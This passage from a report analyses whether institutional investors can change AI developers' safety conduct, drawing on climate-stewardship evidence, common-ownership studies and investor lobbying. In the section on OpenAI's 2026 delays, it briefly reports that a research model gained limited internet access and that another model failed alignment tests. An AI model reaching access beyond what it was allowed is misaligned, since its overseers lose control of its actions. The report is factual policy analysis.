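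Investors in the coalition usually approach companies in small groups. Of 76 companies, 52 had responded in some way by late 2025. Chipmakers, telecom operators and software companies were mostly willing to talk, but the largest American cloud companies often avoided dialogue. These cloud companies build or finance much of the most advanced AI, so the coalition has had the least contact with the companies a universal owner would most want to reach. The World Benchmarking Alliance suggests a structured plan for increasing pressure on companies that don't respond. American members would have to design one carefully, given the SEC's warning about Climate Action 100+.

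In October 2026 investors with more than $11 trillion published joint expectations on AI governance. The statement probably came from the same coalition, since Caldecott says it covers the same four subjects. He calls it important but says it avoids the issues investors disagree on. For example, it doesn't address whether developers should let anyone download their strongest models, or who should pay for the jobs that AI replaces. At a large investor conference that month, he heard many calls for AI policies but very little about what they should contain.

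Caldecott and colleagues at the Silicon Boundaries project list 15 questions on which reasonable investors might disagree. Five concern the most advanced AI, including whether to slow progress and whether developers should submit to independent audits. They also describe seven typical investor outlooks. A "safety first" investor worries most about catastrophe, a "growth first" investor about moving too slowly, and a "security first" investor about a rival power taking the lead. All three could sign a statement asking for published principles and board oversight, but they would probably not agree on a slower release, which helps explain why such a broad coalition doesn't ask for one.

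In *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Roundtable participants discussed what investors could achieve in the real world, which actions they could take, and what support they would need. The Initiative concludes that investors could play a larger part in AI governance, and that the field has given them little attention.

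Most participants worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed shares. They know what a manager can realistically ask of Microsoft, but they also have a professional interest in a larger role for stewardship. A portfolio manager whose bonus depends on AI shares might have given different answers. The focus on listed shares also makes the work less useful for OpenAI, where index funds have no direct vote.

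### Requests by type

The next table sorts the 17 proposals by their main request. Fifteen of them appear in the earlier table. Of the other two, one asked Amazon in 2025 to assess whether its board was set up to oversee AI, and one asked Meta's board in 2026 to oversee a data protection assessment of its chatbots. The last column lists the policies and joint statements above that make the same kind of request.

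| Type of request | Proposals | Policies and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 14 | All |
| Board oversight | 2 | All |
| Audits and testing | 1 | Norges, L&G and the coalition |
| Limits on use | 0 | Norges in part, through extra controls |
| Slower release | 0 | None |

Reports and audits can also change what a company does. A report on how armed forces use Microsoft's AI could lead the company to cancel a contract, and an audit could delay a release if it found a dangerous flaw. Norges's call for independent verification is therefore the closest thing in these policies to a request for slower development, and it fits the argument for caution better than most of the proposals do. A report on training data might protect authors and users, but it would do little to prevent the accidents and attacks that could damage a whole portfolio.

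The law partly shapes the form of these requests. The ordinary-business exclusion encourages campaigners to ask for reports, and antitrust risk discourages investors from jointly asking for slower releases. Investors may therefore want more caution than the table suggests, and some may say so in private meetings.

### Enthusiasm for AI, and doubts about its cost

Another, simpler explanation is that most investors like what AI is doing for their portfolios. In a survey by the asset manager Nuveen that Majority Action cites, 96% of 800 institutional investors said they were actively investing in AI, and 75% expected it to raise economic productivity profoundly. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that polls the public, investors and corporate leaders about AI every quarter, found that 96% of investors expect AI to have a positive effect on innovation. The figure for the public was 70%, up from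 58% in autumn 2025.

Investors who expect AI to help innovation can still want developers to spend more on safety, since AI could also cause a serious accident. But they will tend to see a delay as costly, so campaigners for slower releases would have to persuade them that preventing accidents is worth postponing growth.

In November 2026 SOC Investment Group announced the newest proposals, for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It is asking each company to report how much revenue its AI products earn and how much they would need to earn for a competitive return on what the company has invested. SOC says none of the companies has disclosed either figure. It also notes that the leading laboratories acknowledge serious and perhaps existential risks from the pace of AI, but its proposals don't address those risks.

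The reports could still affect the AI race. If they showed that new data centers were unlikely to pay for themselves, the companies might build fewer, and developers would have less computing power for training new models. If they showed high returns, shareholders would have a reason to ask for more data centers.

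## Whether shareholder pressure changes what companies do

A request for a report or an audit reduces risk only if the developer then behaves differently. Gosling's second test is whether there is evidence that investors have the tools to change a developer's behavior. Gosling breaks this into three steps: investors' action must have an effect that the company notices, managers must respond by changing what the company does, and other companies must not cancel out the improvement. Investors have pressed AI developers for only a few years, so the best evidence comes from climate change, where investors have made demands of hundreds of companies and researchers can measure the results.

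### The Big Three and carbon emissions

*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) compared companies' emissions in 24 countries between 2005 and 2018 with the stakes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had held a year earlier. Among large companies (those in the MSCI World index), a rise of about two percentage points in the three managers' combined stake was associated with about 2% lower emissions. The link appeared only where they held more than 3–4% of a company, and it was stronger at companies the managers were more likely to meet. There was no such link among smaller companies.

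The managers might have owned more of the companies that were already cutting emissions. To check, the researchers used the Russell 1000, an index of the largest thousand American companies, and the Russell 2000, an index of the next two thousand. A company that falls just below the Russell 1000 cutoff becomes one of the largest in the Russell 2000, so index funds buy more of its shares for reasons that have little to do with pollution. When Big Three ownership rose by one percentage point in this way, emissions were 5–7% lower.

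Ormazabal and colleagues say, however, their evidence does not prove that the managers caused the cuts. It is also unclear how the managers would have done so, since even BlackRock, the most active of the three, met with only 9% of its portfolio companies in the year the researchers examined. Gosling adds that the 2% fall was a one-off, and that nobody tested whether the companies polluted less or just sold their dirtiest plants.

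An effect of this size would also prevent less harm in AI. Every ton of carbon does some damage, so cutting a company's emissions by 2% prevents about 2% of the harm they cause, but testing a dangerous model for 2% longer may not prevent any harm.

### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+, the investor coalition that the SEC criticised in October, is the largest attempt at joint pressure so far. By 2023 it had more than 700 members, who together owned an average of 19.5% of the companies they targeted. *2024 company assessments show decarbonisation is underway*, by the Australian investor group IGCC, reports that 65% of these companies had reduced their emissions intensity (emissions per unit of output) in the past year. It does not compare them with companies that the coalition did not target, which may have improved just as much.

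Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, makes that comparison. The coalition chose its first 100 targets by ranking companies on their estimated 2015 emissions. The estimates were so rough that only 46 of the 100 were also in another data provider's top 100. Which big polluters made the list was therefore partly a matter of luck, which makes the list almost as useful as a randomized experiment. Investors then picked 61 more companies using their own judgment. Hastreiter compared both groups with similar polluters outside the coalition's list, before and after the campaign began.

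| Outcome | Companies chosen by ranking | Companies chosen by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Climate reporting | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emissions intensity | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Target for 2025 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Target for 2035 | No clear effect | Clearly more ambitious |
| Target for 2050 | Weak sign of more ambition | Clearly more ambitious |

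The coalition had a clear effect only on long-term targets, and mainly at companies the investors had picked themselves. Those companies may have been about to set such targets anyway. Some investors told Hastreiter that choosing receptive companies is part of the art of engagement. This is a sensible way to use a small team, but it makes the coalition's success rate hard to interpret. The coalition's influence also did not clearly grow with its stake, which weakens the case for expecting a bigger coalition to succeed at AI developers where a smaller one has failed.

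The emissions data end in 2022, and the coalition didn't explicitly ask for actual cuts until 2023, so an effect could still appear. Other researchers have found that the targeted companies did cut their emissions intensity, but they measured emissions per dollar of revenue, which makes an oil company look cleaner whenever the oil price rises. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to the coalition, so has no obvious motive to find that the coalition failed.

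### New directors at ExxonMobil

Shareholders can replace directors as well as ask for changes. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the company's twelve board seats. Each of the Big Three voted for at least two of the fund's candidates. The fund had argued that Exxon was investing badly and had no good plan for a world that used less oil, so it was promising to make Exxon itself more valuable.

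The following January, Exxon announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. This excludes emissions from customers burning the fuel it sells, which make up most of the total. In 2024 Exxon completed its purchase of Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion, and it now produces more oil and gas than before the vote. Production might have grown even faster under the old board, but replacing a quarter of the directors did not reduce it, if that was what investors wanted. At most of the leading AI developers, investors couldn't replace even that many directors, because founders or a foundation control the board.

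### Requests that companies accept

Dimson, Karakaş and Li studied the private requests that one large investor made to American companies between 1999 and 2009. According to Gosling, companies did what the investor asked in 13% of environmental and social cases, and in 10% of climate change cases. When several investors worked together, the success rate approached 50%. Studies of other investors found that between 22% and 53% of environmental requests succeeded.

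These rates overstate how much companies changed, because many of the requests were only for companies to publish information or start a program. Where researchers measured environmental performance afterwards, the typical gain was at most equivalent to rising 10 to 15 places in a ranking of 100 companies.

Successful requests also tended to precede a rise in the company's share price or a fall in its risk. Gosling concludes that investors mostly win changes that are good for the company too. A universal owner, however, needs a company to give up profit so that others in the portfolio gain. The evidence therefore gives much more support for asking a developer for an audit that would protect its reputation than for asking it to delay a profitable release.

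Investors have reached a similar view. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?* (Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes, 2026) reports on five workshops that the London School of Economics held in late 2025 in New York, Amsterdam, London and Singapore. Representatives of more than 60 asset owners and managers, with $40–50 trillion between them, took part. They called stewardship their most dependable tool, but said it had improved disclosure and encouraged targets without materially changing the path of emissions. They also didn't believe they could make a board adopt a strategy it considered commercially damaging. Most participants ran responsible-investment teams and had reason to exaggerate their influence, so their modest assessment of it is fairly convincing.

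Gosling and colleagues recommend asking for changes that companies can afford. Their example is stopping leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from oil and gas wells. Companies can do this cheaply without changing their strategy, and investors can use satellite data to check whether they have. Investors who asked for this won some commitments, but those who asked oil companies to produce less or move into renewable energy largely failed. Publishing safety tests or protecting models better against theft would be the AI equivalent of fixing leaks, and delaying a major release would be closer to producing less oil. But investors have no equivalent of satellite data for checking how carefully a developer tests a model before release.

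### Changed policies and changed conduct

A new policy may not change what a company does, though investors can easily count it as a success. In 2019, 70 of 1,972 large companies had promised to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century. By 2024, 1,236 had. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) compared companies that made the promise with similar ones that did not, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. The estimates suggest small reductions but are too imprecise to confirm them.

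They also found that some of the harder management changes, those that build climate into a company's strategy, often began shortly before the promise. An investor who saw the promise first could easily think it had caused the new practices, when both came from a change already under way.

However, Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026) conclude in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms* that adopting science-based targets, which an outside body checks, leads companies to cut emissions. If the outside checking is what causes the cuts, an AI safety policy that independent auditors test should change a developer's behavior more than one that the developer enforces alone.

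Most of the AI proposals at the four large technology companies asked for disclosure, so even complete success might change only documents. To see whether conduct had changed, an investor would need to know things like these:

- how long the developer tested each model, and whether it shortened the tests when a rival was ahead
- how much computing power and staff time it spent on safety
- whether it ever postponed or cancelled a release because of a failed test
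- whether it relaxed its standards when a model was about to miss them

### Common ownership without any pressure

Shareholders might slow competition between AI developers without asking for anything, if executives give some weight (*λ*) to the profits of rivals that the same shareholders also own shares in.

The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) compared fares on American routes where the competing airlines had more or fewer shareholders in common, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3–7% on the average route. They also tested this with BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes more than others for reasons unrelated to air travel.

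Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) dispute the result. The usual measure of common ownership on a route combines shareholders' stakes with the airlines' market shares, and they found that the link with fares came from the market shares. The result also depended on an assumption about how much control shareholders kept while an airline was bankrupt. It is also hard to see how an index fund manager that spends a few days a year on each company would influence the fare from Denver to Dallas.

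If the airline result is right and applies to AI, companies with the same large shareholders should compete less on speed. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet have much the same index fund shareholders, yet all three have spent enormous sums to get ahead in AI. This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. If common ownership lengthened a six-month release cycle by 5%, each model would arrive about nine days later, a delay too short for anyone to notice.

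The theory also predicts little effect so far at developers that are founder-controlled, unlisted or newly listed. A common owner might even want more research, since discoveries at one of its developers can help the others. There is little evidence, beyond a disputed result about air fares, that ownership by index funds will by itself ease the AI race.

### OpenAI's delays and who gets the credit

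The clearest delays of 2026 happened at OpenAI, where index funds have no direct vote. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access.

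OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

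None of these accounts cites shareholder pressure. Investors could have pressed OpenAI privately, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has its own reasons to avoid a scandal. But the published explanations, a security failure and poor test results, are sufficient on their own.

Comparing a company's conduct before and after a shareholder campaign can credit the campaign with changes the company would have made anyway. If a group of pension funds had written to OpenAI in July asking it to pause when its safety controls failed, they could have claimed success by October, and a before-and-after comparison would have appeared to support them. The same problem makes it hard to judge a campaign that asked 44 technology companies to publish AI principles. Nineteen did so, but companies were also publishing such principles without being asked.

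The best way to find out whether companies would have changed without pressure is to choose at random which ones to ask. In an experiment by Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel that Gosling describes, an index provider wrote to 300 randomly chosen companies out of the 1,227 in its funds, telling them to set a science-based target if they wanted to stay in its climate indexes. A year later, 21% of them had committed to a target, compared with 15.7% of the companies that received no letter. Without this comparison, the provider could have claimed credit for all 21%, although about three quarters of those companies would probably have committed anyway.

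There are too few leading AI developers for an experiment like this, though investors could run one on the hundreds of companies that build AI into their products. At the developers, a researcher would have to look for more specific signs of investor influence. The evidence would be strong if a developer adopted an unusual measure soon after investors requested it, rivals that received no request didn't adopt it, and board papers listed the request as a reason. A change that every developer made after the same accident would be weak evidence.

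### Displacement to other developers

Even a real change at one company can fail at the last of Gosling's steps. Over the past decade, institutional investors' portfolios became much less carbon-intensive, but global emissions did not fall. Gosling cites evidence that pollution moved to state-owned and private companies that attract less attention. In one study, companies responded to environmental incidents mainly by selling polluting plants, and total pollution did not fall under the new owners. Private coal producers likewise raised output while listed ones cut theirs.

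AI work could move between companies faster than coal mining, because no one has to sell a physical asset such as a mine first. If a listed developer delays a model, its customers can switch to a rival's within days, its researchers can change jobs, and another company can rent its computing power. Some of the business would go to founder-controlled, unlisted or Chinese developers.

This changes the universal owner's calculation more than a low success rate does. If a developer refuses a request, the investor loses only the cost of asking. If the developer agrees and a rival takes its place, the investor loses value at the developer and gets little in return. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $4 billion and, if no rival filled the gap, gain other listed companies $10 billion. The owner of the whole market comes out ahead only if rivals cancel less than 60% of that gain. (It may recover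 part of the $4 billion through any rivals it owns.)

How much activity shifts to competitors depends on what shareholders ask for and how far behind the competitors are. An audit that runs alongside normal work gives customers no reason to leave. A six-month delay gives them a good reason if a competitor has an equally capable model, but not if the nearest competitor is a year behind.

Bank lending to coal is a more hopeful precedent. Coal companies depend heavily on groups of banks for loans, and many banks have adopted policies against financing coal. Power companies that relied more on those banks were 41% more likely to retire coal plants early. Gosling estimates that this raised the yearly closure rate from about 3% to 4.5%. These companies had few other lenders. AI developers also depend on a few suppliers for chips and data centers. But coal was already declining in many of these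 markets when banks withdrew, while AI's suppliers would be giving up some of their fastest-growing business.

### Lobbying for rules instead

A law that required safety tests would bind founder-controlled and unlisted developers as well as those where shareholders have power. It would also solve the problem of one developer slowing down alone, at least within the country that passed it. Investors could campaign for it together without most of the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

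Gosling and colleagues think policy is perhaps the most influential tool investors have on climate change, and they describe three levels of ambition. The AI examples in the table are rough equivalents.

| Level | Climate example | AI equivalent | What investors do on climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on disclosure | Reporting climate risks | Reporting accidents and test results | Most are comfortable with it |
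| Rules that make good investments pay | Making offshore wind worth building | Liability rules that reward careful developers | Fewer take part |
| Rules for the whole economy | A carbon price | Mandatory tests before release | Mostly sign joint letters |

Methane is again the best example of success. Coordinated lobbying by investors preceded stricter methane rules in the United States and Europe, and Gosling and colleagues credit it with helping to bring them about. But they offer no comparison that would separate the investors' influence from that of scientists, campaigners and governments. The Environmental Defense Fund supported the methane campaign and also helped pay for their report. The evidence that investors' lobbying works is therefore weaker than the evidence on engagement, and the case for lobbying depends more on what a law could do than on evidence that investors can get one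 passed.

Few investors have tried very hard. By the end of 2024, 127 investors had published climate targets under two leading frameworks, but only five mentioned engaging with public policy. Workshop participants said they lacked expertise, feared political retaliation and doubted that lobbying was their job. Pension funds have the incentive to engage but lack the skills, and asset managers, who often have those skills, have little incentive to use them. Both groups would probably find AI harder, because few of their staff understand how developers test models and any proposal to slow American companies would meet fierce political opposition.

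Investors might also lobby for lighter rules on AI. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* suggests redirecting the largest managers' skill at lobbying, which they have so far used to protect their own interests. A manager whose biggest funds have nearly half their money in AI-related companies could decide that lighter rules serve those interests.

A more modest option is to ask companies to lobby in line with what they say in public. Gosling cites evidence that some companies present themselves as green while lobbying against climate rules, and argues that investors can insist on consistency without telling a board which policies to support. A shareholder in Microsoft or Alphabet could ask it to publish its positions on AI safety bills, along with those of its trade associations. Publishing them would cost the company almost nothing, and investors could see whether a developer that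 says competition forces it to move quickly is also opposing rules that would slow its rivals.
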